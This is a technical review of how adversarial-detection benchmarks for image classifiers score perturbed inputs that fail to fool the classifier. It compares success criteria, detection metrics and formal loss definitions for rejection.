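# Failed attacks in adversarial detection benchmarks: whether to discard perturbed inputs that do not fool the classifier

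## Perturbed inputs, detectors and detection scores

Adversarial detection is the task of identifying inputs that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err. To test a program for this task, called a detector, researchers run an attack on ordinary images, mix the altered images with unaltered ones, and count how often the detector sorts them correctly. The result depends partly on whether the researchers keep or discard altered images that do not fool the model.

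Suppose an attack alters 1,000 images, and the classifier gets 450 of them wrong and the other 550 right. A tester could reward the detector for flagging all 1,000, reward it for flagging the 450 and passing the 550, or discard the 550 and score it on the 450 alone. The same detector output can receive a different score under each of these rules.

### Classifiers and attacks

The model under attack is usually a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on detection concerns images. A common dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable class.

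An attack starts from a natural input, which is an unaltered input from the test set, and searches for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. The output is a perturbed input, whether or not the search succeeded. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a specific one.

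The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the maximum distance allowed between the natural input and the perturbed one, as measured by a chosen norm. If an attack raises one colour value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged, the L∞ norm of the perturbation is 0.04, the largest single change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.05. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, which is 0.07.

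A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its norm. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale), an attack may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 0.031. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L1 distance of about 96.

Why would an attack ever return an image that does not fool the classifier? Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, write down two versions of the attacker's problem. The original version asks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, so any solution fools the classifier by definition. That problem is hard to solve, and attacks commonly tackle a looser one:

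x′ = the input within distance ε of x that maximises ℓ(x, x′)

Here ℓ is some measure of how far the classifier's output has moved from the right answer, or from its output on the natural input. The looser problem does not require the label to change. For example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the oldest attacks, works out for each colour value whether an increase or a decrease would raise the classifier's error. It then moves every value by ε in that direction and stops. If this single step is too short to change the label, the attack has failed, but it still returns an image. DeepFool keeps stepping towards the nearest class boundary until the label changes, so it should rarely fail.

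The share of attacks that fail varies widely. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reports how often its classifiers stayed correct under attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one attack was projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps from a random starting point inside the budget. The classifier still got 65.95% of the perturbed digits right with an L1 budget of 10, 25.74% with a budget of 15, and 4.95% with a budget of 20. On CIFAR-10, the same attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 left 0.78% correct, while an attack that rotates and shifts the picture left 52.57% correct. The invented case of 550 failures in 1,000 is therefore plausible.

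### What a detector does

A detector works alongside the classifier and gives each input a score. It flags the input as adversarial if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise accepts it as natural. Designs differ in what the score measures. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to the classifier's inner layers and trained it to output the probability that an input is adversarial. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, detected tampering without training a second network. They simplified the image, for instance by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and treated a large change in the classifier's output as a sign of tampering. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, tracked how each block of the network moves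 the input on its way to a label and looked for unusual paths.

The obvious alternative to detecting perturbed inputs is to classify them correctly. Researchers tried this early on, and Carlini and Wagner report that recent work turned to detection because most of these defences failed. Detection is also useful in itself. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a semi-autonomous system could respond to a warning by switching off autonomous operation and asking for a human. Xu and colleagues add that the operator of an online service could use detection to identify malicious clients and exclude their inputs.

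Detecting adversarial examples has proved harder than it first appeared. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the published detection schemes they examined, using attacks designed for the purpose. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, then gave a theoretical reason to doubt detection claims. He showed how to turn any detector that withstands attacks at distance ε into a classifier that withstands attacks at distance ε/2, though the classifier is far too slow to use. When he applied this result to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any known at the time. Given this record, the way a benchmark computes its detection scores deserves scrutiny.

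### Four kinds of test input

Two facts sort the inputs in a detection test: whether an attack produced the input, and whether the classifier gets it wrong.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taken unaltered from the test set | natural, correctly classified | natural, misclassified |
| Output of an attack | perturbed, non-fooling | perturbed, fooling |

The top right cell is easy to forget because no attacker is involved, but it can be large. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Aldahdooh and colleagues trained correctly classified 89.11% of natural test images, leaving about 1,090 errors in a test set of 10,000. Their classifier for Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, reached 65%, so it misclassified roughly one natural image in three. Flagging such an image may well prevent a mistake, but the standard scores count the flag as a false alarm because nobody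 tampered with the image.

Some testers remove these inputs beforehand. *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, for example, *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* (2021)

One evaluation used only the 9,125 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Granese and colleagues define their counts over every natural input in the test set.

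A fooling input is a perturbed input that the classifier gets wrong, and any other perturbed input is non-fooling, though benchmarks differ in what they count as wrong. The attack success rate, s, is the share of perturbed inputs that are fooling inputs; for the 1,000 images it is 0.45. The common term "adversarial example" blurs this distinction. Karkar and colleagues define an adversarial sample as one that changes the classifier's answer, which excludes failed attacks. Xu and colleagues write of "failed adversarial examples", which would be a contradiction under that definition.

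### Detection rates, curves and areas

The detection rate is the share of inputs labelled adversarial that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of inputs labelled natural that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, a detector called MagNet flagged only 0.77% of natural images, but it also flagged only 0.72% of the successful FGSM attacks at a budget of 8/255, which is no better than flagging images at random.

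Both rates depend on the threshold, because the detector flags any input whose score is at or above it. In a small example, five natural inputs have detector scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five perturbed inputs, all of which fool the classifier, have scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95.

| Threshold | Perturbed inputs flagged | Detection rate | Natural inputs flagged | False-positive rate |
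|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Somebody who deploys a detector has to pick one threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that no more than 5% of their natural training images exceeded, and the false-positive rate on fresh images was between 3.98% and 8.33%, depending on the dataset. Somebody who compares detectors may instead use the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number.

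That area is the probability that a random adversarial-labelled input scores higher than a random natural-labelled one, with ties counting half. The ten inputs above form 25 such pairs. The perturbed input scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. In the other three pairs, the perturbed input scores 0.30 against 0.35, 0.30 against 0.60, and 0.55 against 0.60. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

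FPR at 95% is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector flags 95% of the adversarial-labelled inputs. With only five perturbed inputs, the detector must flag all of them, because four out of five is 80%. The threshold therefore has to drop to 0.30, and the FPR at 95% is 40%. Without the lowest-scoring perturbed input, the threshold could stay at 0.55 and the false-positive rate would be 20%.

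The choice between AUROC and FPR at 95% can change which detector ranks higher, separately from any decision about failed attacks. Granese and colleagues ran five detectors on CIFAR-10 under a strict rule that gives credit for an image only if the detector flags every successful attack on it. Feature squeezing had a higher AUROC than MagNet (66.4% against 64.6%) but a worse FPR at 95% (73.6% against 69.7%).

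### Three treatments of a failed attack

Computing any of these scores requires a label for every input counted. By convention, natural inputs count as natural and fooling inputs count as adversarial. There is no set convention for non-fooling inputs, and a benchmark has three options for them. The table applies each option to the 1,000 perturbed images, with 1,000 natural images added for comparison.

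| Treatment of the 550 non-fooling inputs | Labelled adversarial | Labelled natural | A flag on a non-fooling input counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | a detection |
| Score as natural | 450 | 1,550 | a false positive |
| Leave out | 450 | 1,000 | nothing |

In this report, filtering means removing perturbed inputs that do not fool the classifier before scoring the detector. Granese and colleagues built this step into their framework as a "sifter" that discards every perturbed image the classifier still gets right. Xu and colleagues left failed attacks out of their AUROC but also reported how often the detector flagged them. Reporting failed attacks separately distinguishes the detection rate on fooling inputs (D_f) from the detection rate on non-fooling inputs (D_n), which a single detection rate can combine.

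*Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* puts all 9,125 perturbed images in one class, including those that did not fool the classifier. According to the paper, this should have little effect for two of its three attacks, because few attempts failed. FGSM failed more often, and the paper leaves the implications for that attack to future work.

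## When a perturbed input counts as failing to fool the classifier

Discarding failed attacks requires a test for failure, and researchers do not all use the same one. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, whether or not the attack succeeds. He points out that if the term covered only inputs that the model gets wrong, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 1. Researchers who count every output of an attack as adversarial still need a test for failure to measure that error rate.

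### What to compare the answer with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the classifier's answer with. Let x be the natural input, x′ the perturbed input, h the classifier and c the true label. An attack succeeds under each definition when:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the answer differs from the classifier's answer on the natural input;
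- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the natural input's true label;
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer differs from the perturbed input's own true label.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier has mislabeled the perturbed input. In their test problems, the inputs are strings of bits. For example, the true label might be 1 if the first two bits are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and the classifier might have learned this rule perfectly. If an attacker changes 11 to 01, the classifier correctly answers 0, but the attack still counts as a success under the other two definitions.

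The error-region test is usually impractical for images because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, perturbed inputs do not normally come with labels. Benchmarks therefore reuse the natural image's label, which is safe as long as the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. But *MEAD*, by Granese and colleagues, uses L∞ budgets of up to 0.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to move every value to the middle of the scale and turn any photograph into a uniform grey square. If the photograph showed a cat, the grey square would count as fooling the classifier if it were classified as anything other than a cat.

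That leaves two criteria in practical use. In *MEAD*, a perturbed input fools the classifier if the classifier's answer differs from the true label. *GAT* (2019), another detection paper, also explicitly requires misclassification. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) instead state the attacker's goal as changing the answer the classifier gives on the natural input. Karkar and colleagues define adversarial samples the same way.

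The two criteria are easy to confuse. *A Minimax Approach* takes its evaluation from *MEAD*, including the filtering step, but the two papers define a successful attack differently. Researchers also disagree about which criterion Szegedy and colleagues used when they popularized the study of adversarial examples. *MEAD* credits the true-label version to them, while Diochnos and colleagues list them among the users of the changed-answer version.

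### Images that the classifier already gets wrong

The two criteria can disagree only when the classifier mislabels the natural image, because otherwise its original answer is the true label.

The true-label and changed-answer criteria can disagree when the classifier is wrong about the original input, for example when it labels a photograph of a cat "dog". If an attack alters some pixels and the classifier still outputs "dog", the perturbed photograph is fooling under the true-label criterion, even though the attack did not change the answer, and non-fooling under the changed-answer criterion. If the output changes to "cat", the photograph is non-fooling under the true-label criterion, but the changed-answer criterion counts the corrected mistake as a successful attack. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that under prediction change the original answer may be wrong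 and the new one may be right.

The classifier misclassified 450 of the 1,000 perturbed images used earlier. Suppose it had already misclassified 70 of the natural images. After the attack, 50 of these keep the same wrong answer, 10 get a different wrong answer and 10 become correct. The attack also turns 390 of the 930 correct answers into errors. The true-label criterion gives 390 + 50 + 10 = 450 fooling inputs, and the changed-answer criterion gives 390 + 10 + 10 = 410. Filtering would remove 550 images under the first criterion and 590 under the second. The sets it keeps differ by 60 images, with 50 kept only under the true-label criterion and 10 only under the changed-answer criterion.

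The choice between the true-label and changed-answer criteria matters more when the classifier is less accurate. *A Minimax Approach* used classifiers that correctly classified 93.3% of natural test images from CIFAR-10 and 95.5% from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, so the two criteria would disagree on few images. Karkar and colleagues attacked every test image, including those the classifier had already misclassified. Their standard networks correctly classified 92.52% of CIFAR-10, 74.38% of CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 65.14% of Tiny-ImageNet. An attack that left the Tiny-ImageNet images unchanged would have a success rate of about 35% under the true-label criterion and zero under the changed-answer criterion.

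A published success rate can include errors that the model makes without any attack. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, attacked six models that label records from industrial equipment as normal or anomalous. They define a successful attack as one that changes the model's answer, but they calculate the success rate as the share of true anomalies that the model misses. On data from electric vehicle charging stations, the CatBoost model missed 7.9% of anomalies with no perturbation. The strongest attack at a perturbation budget of 0.11 raised this to 16.5%, so the error rate before the attack was nearly half the reported success rate. Meskini and colleagues include the zero-perturbation figure to account for the model's own mistakes, and readers can subtract it.

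In their results, weak attacks also seem to correct errors sometimes. A random forest caught 91.0% of the anomalies without an attack and 91.2% under the weakest of the four attacks at a budget of 0.01, so the perturbation must have corrected slightly more answers on anomalies than it made wrong.

Whether an attack tends to correct the classifier's errors depends partly on the attack's objective. The untargeted attacks described in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) lower the probability of the class the classifier currently predicts. When the classifier calls the cat a dog, such an attack pushes the answer away from "dog" and possibly towards "cat". An attack that lowers the probability of the true label would push the answer away from "cat" instead. *MEAD* includes attacks of this second kind, as well as attacks that maximize the difference between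 the classifier's outputs on the original and perturbed images. If an attack that maximizes this difference changes "dog" to "cat", it has succeeded by its own objective, but the true-label filter discards the result.

Many protocols avoid the problem by attacking only images that the classifier labels correctly. Diochnos and colleagues show that a change in prediction coincides with a real error when the classifier is right on the natural input and the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Starting from correctly classified images guarantees the first condition, and a small perturbation budget is meant to ensure the second.

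Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) follow this protocol in *Learning to Verify*. Their classifier for STL-10, another ten-class image collection, averaged 74.26% accuracy on the official test set, so they could not use about a quarter of those images for an attack. The detection score therefore describes only images that the classifier classifies correctly. Attacks on two classifiers with different errors also start from different images, unless the tester uses only the images that both classify correctly.

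### Missing the intended class

A targeted attack can cause an error and still fail. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label an image of a cat as a ship, but it labels the image as a dog. Malinin and Gales explain that, for the attacker, only the target class counts as success. The system's designer does not know whether the attacker had a target, and may count any attack that affects the prediction as a success. For untargeted attacks, the two viewpoints are the same.

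Malinin and Gales measure success from the attacker's viewpoint. In one experiment, they tried to change the classifier's answer to its second most probable class without raising its measured uncertainty. The attack reached the target in almost 100% of cases against an ordinary network, but in only 45% and 40% of cases against two versions of a prior network, a classifier trained to express high uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. The remaining 55% and 60% could include both images whose label never changed and images that were assigned to a third class. The success rate does not separate these outcomes, but the difference matters to the classifier's designer because the second group consists of errors.

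Vashagh and Razavi-Far apply the strictest rule of the detection papers discussed here. Each of their evaluations keeps 1,000 perturbed images that reached a class chosen in advance, with 100 images for each target class. A cat image that the classifier labels a dog is dropped if the target was another class. Equal quotas suit their detector, which uses a separate threshold for each predicted class, because every threshold gets tested equally often. But readers can't tell from a fixed quota of successes how many attempts failed, so the attack success rate has to appear beside it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also argue that a credible evaluation should report attack success, so that nobody credits the detector for a weak attack.

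The designer's criterion seems better for a general-purpose detector, because labeling a cat as anything else is a mistake. The attacker's criterion is more appropriate when the danger is one specific error, such as a face-recognition system admitting a stranger as a particular employee.

### Attacks crafted on a different classifier

An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier may train a substitute, attack the substitute, and send the resulting inputs to the real classifier. Researchers call this a transferred attack. The real classifier may still correctly classify an input that fools the substitute.

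The classifier that the detector protects should determine whether a perturbed input has failed, because its mistakes are the ones that cause harm. When a study covers several classifiers, though, filtering by each one's own answers can produce different test sets from a single run of an attack. Meskini and colleagues built one small neural network as the substitute and sent its perturbed records to all six models. With one attack at a budget of 0.31, CatBoost missed 31.5% of the anomalies in the charging-station data, while a multilayer perceptron (a neural network) missed 22.4%.

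The tester also has to use the protected classifier to check the starting images. If the tester selects images that the substitute labels correctly, the protected classifier may get some of them wrong. The true-label and changed-answer criteria can then disagree again, even though the protocol appears to have prevented this.

Malinin and Gales tested a milder form of transfer by training five copies of each type of network from different random seeds and using the attacks made for each copy against the others. Few of these attacks both succeeded and escaped detection. The images may have failed to fool the copy they were tested on, or its detector may have caught them, and we can only determine which from that copy's classifications.

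When several attacks start from the same natural image, some may fail while others succeed. Granese and colleagues describe an image on which one attack fails and three succeed, and the detector flags the outputs of the three successful attacks. They discard the image when testing the first attack alone, but count it as a true positive when testing the attacks together. Their formula for a true positive, read literally, conflicts with this because it requires every attack to fool the classifier. Their explanation in words is more sensible, since failure should be judged separately for each perturbed input, and one failed attempt should not remove the successful attempts on the same image.

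### Random noise and returned originals

Random noise can alter as many pixels as an attack without changing the classifier's answer, so we can't tell a noisy image from a failed attack by the answer alone. But nobody chose the noise to cause a mistake, so the noisy image is not adversarial under Goodfellow's definition. It is also not a perturbed input in the sense used here, because no attack produced it.

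Karkar and colleagues came close to comparing failed attacks with random perturbations. They labelled failed attacks as adversarial, and they also tried adding a randomly perturbed copy of each image to the detector's training data with the label "clean". The extra copies did not improve accuracy. In that trial, two altered images could have opposite labels even though neither changed the classifier's answer. A benchmark that makes this distinction has to record how each image was made, because no success criterion can recover that information afterwards.

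In the last case, the attack program returns the natural image when its search fails. This is an unaltered failure, so it has none of the traces that a detector might pick up in an altered failure, where the pixels changed but the classifier was not fooled. If the benchmark keeps the unaltered image and labels it adversarial, the same image appears in the test under both labels, and no detector can separate the two copies.

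Filtering by the changed-answer criterion always removes failed attacks that return the image unaltered, but the true-label criterion keeps them if the classifier had already misclassified the natural image. Malinin and Gales avoid this problem by defining an attack to yield either a successful perturbed input or an empty set. An empty set still counts as a failure, but no image goes to the detector. A tester using other software can compare each output with its natural image and record exact matches separately.

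The table shows which inputs each criterion would keep or discard. For transferred attacks, the criteria apply to the protected classifier's output. The entries hold when the attacker's target is neither the true label nor the classifier's original prediction. For comparison, the table also includes random noise, with the criteria applied as if an attack had produced it.

| Case | Answer differs from true label | Answer differs from original answer | Answer is the target class | Differs from true label, correct starts only |
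|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, right before and after | discard | discard | discard | discard |
| Right before, wrong after, target missed | keep | keep | discard | keep |
| Altered, same wrong answer before and after | keep | discard | discard | never attacked |
| Wrong before, right after | discard | keep | discard | never attacked |
| Transferred, fools only the substitute; protected classifier right before and after | discard | discard | discard | discard |
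| Random noise, right before and after | discard | discard | discard | discard |
| Random noise, same wrong answer before and after | keep | discard | discard | never attacked |
| Original returned, classifier right | discard | discard | discard | discard |
| Original returned, classifier wrong | keep | discard | discard | never attacked |

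## Whether a non-fooling input has a correct label

Once testers have chosen a success criterion, they still have to decide what a detector should do with the perturbed inputs that don't meet it. One answer is that the detector can't go wrong on them. The argument has four steps:

1. A detector exists to stop wrong answers from reaching the user.
2. If it accepts a non-fooling input, the user gets a right answer.
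3. If it flags the input, it turns away something that an attacker tampered with, which does no harm.
4. So neither decision is an error, and the input should not count against the detector.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) say in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* that the detection rate alone is not enough to compare detectors, because unsuccessful adversarial examples "do not have to be detected". In their MNIST tests, only 11% of the images perturbed by untargeted FGSM attacks fooled one of the networks. A detection rate over all of those images would mostly reflect inputs that the classifier got right.

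Taken literally, the quoted words mean only that a detector should not be penalized for accepting a failed attack. Under step 4, it is not penalized for flagging one either. The undetected rate, proposed by Qin and colleagues, in effect penalizes neither response, because only attacks that fool the classifier and pass the detector raise it.

### Stopping errors or catching attackers

Many researchers share step 1's view of the detector's purpose. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) says that a successful attack on a detection defence has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far likewise describe an attacker who knows the detector's decision rule and optimizes to fool both at once. An input that the classifier gets right is not a successful attack in this sense.

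Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, take error prevention further. They call an input "clear" if the model classifies it correctly and "turbid" if it doesn't, regardless of where the input came from. They doubt that a detector can measure human intent any more than it could tell from an image's pixel values whether its maker was left-handed.

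If a detector's purpose is to prevent classification errors, it deserves credit for flagging a natural image that the classifier gets wrong. It should also let a failed attack through, because the input does not fool the classifier, so the correct label for a failed attack is "natural". The conclusion that either label is acceptable also needs step 3, the claim that flagging failed attacks is harmless.

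Karkar and colleagues kept failed attacks in their data partly to detect "any attempted interference with the network". For that purpose, a failed attack should be labelled adversarial, and a detector that accepts it has missed an attack. Metzen and colleagues also labelled their training data by origin, using 0 for original images and 1 for the attack's outputs. Their training set was exactly twice the size of the original one, so they apparently dropped no failed attacks.

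The best reason to flag an attack that failed to fool the classifier is that the attacker may try again. Suppose each attempt on an online service has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier, the detector flags 80% of fooling inputs, and the operator bans a sender at the first flag. The attacker keeps trying until an input fools the classifier without being flagged or the operator bans them.

- If the detector never flags failed attempts, each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer past it and an 8% chance of triggering the ban. The attacker eventually succeeds in 2 out of 10 cases, or 20%.
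- If the detector also flags 80% of failed attempts, the chance of a ban rises to 80% per attempt. The attacker then succeeds in 2 out of 82 cases, or about 2.4%.

Both detectors have the same undetected rate, 2% of individual attempts, but the second is much more useful to this operator.

The benefit depends on whether the operator can identify the sender and whether the attacker has to submit failed attempts. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test perturbed inputs privately and submit only those that fool it. Six of the eight attacks that Karkar and colleagues used assume this kind of access, so their reason for keeping failures is weaker for those six than for the other two, which assume the attacker can only query the classifier.

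Query-based attacks are a better fit for the alarm. Granese and colleagues describe one, the Square Attack, as a random search for a perturbation that improves the attacker's objective at each step. The operator of a real service would receive many of the unsuccessful tries. A benchmark that saves only the attack's final output doesn't test the detector on those tries, which are the failures that would be most useful for an alarm to catch.

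A visible alarm can also help the attacker. Karkar and colleagues tried an attack whose only feedback was whether their detector flagged each input, and it turned 6.8% of the fooling inputs the detector had caught into ones it missed. An operator could log the alarm silently and still return the classifier's answer. That would be harmless when the attack had failed, but the operator doesn't know which flagged inputs are failures, so the classifier's wrong answers to successful attacks would also get through.

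### Whether the accepted answer is right

Step 2 is true by definition if a benchmark compares the classifier's answer with the true label. It can be false under the other criteria. In the earlier example, accepting the 590 images that are non-fooling under the changed-answer criterion would let through 50 wrong answers. The classifier's answer may also be wrong when a targeted attack fails to produce its target class.

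Even the true-label criterion assumes that the perturbed image still shows what the natural image showed. Tramèr discusses a detector that its developers tested on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, which he notes is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often turn a 3 into an image of an 8. If the classifier still output "3", the benchmark would wrongly record a failed attack and a correct classification.

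Qin and colleagues saw something similar when they designed attacks to evade their own detector. Many of the resulting images looked like the target class, so people might misclassify them too. Step 2 is therefore safe only when the budget is small and the benchmark uses the true-label criterion.

### Who pays for a rejection

The claim that flagging a tampered input does no harm is the weakest part of the argument. It makes sense if the attacker and the user are the same person. When someone submits an altered photograph to get past a face-recognition login, refusing the photograph harms nobody else, whether or not the alteration would have worked.

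But the person who needs the classifier's answer often did not alter the input. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a perturbed "speed limit 60" sign. The car may have no suitable response, and a human may have to adjust the speed. If the classifier would have read the sign correctly, the rejection caused the only disruption. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could try to cause rejections, and a benchmark that does not penalize them would not record any damage.

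Counting every rejection of a perturbed image as correct can hide how easily a detector rejects images that have barely changed. Chen and colleagues found this with CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked inputs and then rejects low-confidence inputs. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected just 1.82% of natural test images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% under this rule. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, they could make CCAT reject the image by changing each pixel by 0.02 or less, about five steps on a 0-to-255 scale.

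Compression and sensor noise alter images without an attacker, so the argument for either label doesn't directly apply to these images. But a detector that isn't penalized for flagging slightly altered images may flag them too, which would harm its legitimate users.

The undetected rate is the share of images that are both misclassified and accepted, so it doesn't count correctly classified images that the detector rejects. Qin and colleagues also tested their detector on corrupted digits. With Gaussian noise, their capsule network misclassified 12.1% of the images, and the undetected rate was 0.0%. A detector that rejected every noisy image would get the same rate, even though the network classified the other 87.9% correctly. With JPEG compression, the network misclassified 0.8% of the images and the undetected rate was 0.4%. Rejecting every compressed image would have lowered that rate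 to zero, even though the network classified 99.2% of them correctly.

The harm from wrongly flagging inputs also depends on how common attacks are. Qin and colleagues note that the best detection threshold depends on the probability of an attack, though they set theirs to flag 5% of natural validation images. Echauz and colleagues consider a simple two-class problem where the classifier is right 93% of the time. They build an error detector for an environment where the classifier gets half of all inputs wrong, then use it in ordinary conditions. It flags about 26% of inputs, and the classifier is right on roughly three quarters of those. Reversing the classifier's answer on every flagged input reduces accuracy from 93% to 79%. Rejecting those inputs instead would avoid the new errors but leave about a quarter of all inputs unanswered.

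### Noise that leaves the answer unchanged

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feature-Filter* that a good detector should accept natural noise, which they define here as noise that does not change the classifier's prediction. Their detector removes fine detail from an image and flags the image if this changes the classifier's label. They tested it on photographs from the ImageNet collection with three types of added noise.

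At the mildest setting, the detector accepted 79.4% of images with Gaussian noise, 80.9% with Poisson noise and 79.3% with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels). It therefore flagged about a fifth of the noisy images, though it had flagged no clean images at the same setting in a small test with 50 attacked images. A looser comparison based on the five most probable labels raised the accepted share to between 93% and 95%.

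Labelling noisy images as natural is an old practice. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, put them in the same class as normal images when they built their detector. The detector combines the network's uncertainty with the distance between an image's inner representation and those of training images with the predicted label. They reported an AUROC of 85% to 93% on several standard tasks, with both normal and noisy images counted as natural. They also complained that nobody knew how the detector by Metzen and colleagues would respond to random noise. Karkar and colleagues followed the same practice when they labelled noisy training images as clean.

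If the goal is to prevent errors, there is a case for giving failed attacks the same label as harmless noise, since the classifier gives the right answer on both. Liu and colleagues nevertheless score noisy images as natural and leave failed attacks out. Their detector uses only the classifier's labels for the image and its filtered version, which carry no information about who altered the image.

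An alarm, by contrast, has to separate failed attacks from noise of about the same size. That may be possible, since an attack's changes are chosen rather than random. Feinman and colleagues' results are encouraging but don't settle the question, because the MNIST attacks they display beside noisy images of equal perturbation size all fooled the classifier. A detector could recognize such images by signs of the misclassification, which a failed attack lacks.

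### What a rejection costs in formal definitions

Formal definitions of robustness with rejection have to put a number on all this. They treat the classifier and the detector as one function, f, which returns either a class or a rejection. Tramèr defines the loss on a natural input x with true label y as follows:

loss = 1 if f(x) ≠ y, or if f(x′) is a wrong class for some x′ within distance ε of x; otherwise 0

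Averaging this loss over natural inputs gives what Tramèr calls the robust risk with detection. Rejecting a natural input gives a loss of 1, because a rejection is not equal to y. He includes this condition to rule out a defence that rejects everything. For a perturbed input, a rejection and a right answer both give a loss of 0, as in step 4. He therefore accepts the claim that flagging a tampered input is harmless, however small the tampering. If an attacker changes one pixel by the smallest possible amount, the loss for rejecting the image drops from 1 to 0.

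Tramèr turns a robust classifier into a detector by rejecting any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. The detector therefore rejects some perturbed inputs that the classifier labels correctly. If those rejections counted as errors, his proof that the detector withstands attacks at distance ε would fail.

Chen and colleagues replace the free rejection with a cost, ℓ(r), that depends on the distance r between the natural and the perturbed input:

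loss = the highest cost of any x′ within distance ε of x, where a right answer costs 0, a wrong class costs 1 and a rejection costs ℓ(r)

They call the average of this loss the total robust loss. The penalty for rejecting an input never rises with distance, because they reason that a classifier should be able to handle a tiny change, while rejection may be the best available response to a large one. They use two versions of ℓ. The step version is 1 for rejections within a chosen fraction α₀ of the budget and 0 beyond it. The ramp version falls gradually, at a rate set by an exponent t. With t = 2, the penalty for rejecting an image halfway to the budget is 0.25.

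| Definition | Right answer | Wrong class | Rejection of a perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust error | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tramèr | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, step | 0 | 1 | 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, otherwise 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, ramp | 0 | 1 | (1 − r/ε)^t |

Step 2 holds under all of these definitions, because a right answer on a perturbed input adds no loss. Step 3 fails completely under standard robust error. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it fails for small perturbations but holds partly or fully for larger ones. Their definition also modifies step 1, since a system that avoids wrong answers by refusing to answer can still have a high loss.

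The penalty for rejecting an input can change which method looks better. In the MNIST tests with a budget of 0.4, larger than the one used in training, CCAT had a total robust loss of 0.245 when rejecting perturbed images carried no penalty, while four of the competing methods had a loss of 1.000. Penalizing rejections within 5% of the budget raised CCAT's loss to 0.994, and penalizing them within 10% raised it to 1.000, which eliminated its advantage.

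Results for the method that Chen and colleagues propose also depend on the penalty for rejecting an input. The method rejects an input when the classifier's predictions on nearby inputs disagree. At the smaller budget of 0.3, when rejections carried no penalty, one version of it had a loss of 0.039, against 0.060 for a competitor that rejects low-confidence inputs. Under the ramp with t = 2, their method had a loss of 0.133 and the competitor 0.075. They explain that small changes to MNIST digits are easy to classify correctly, while their method tends to reject large ones, which the ramp penalizes. Because the right penalty varies between applications, they recommend reporting results for a range of values of α, the fraction of the budget within which a rejection counts as an error.

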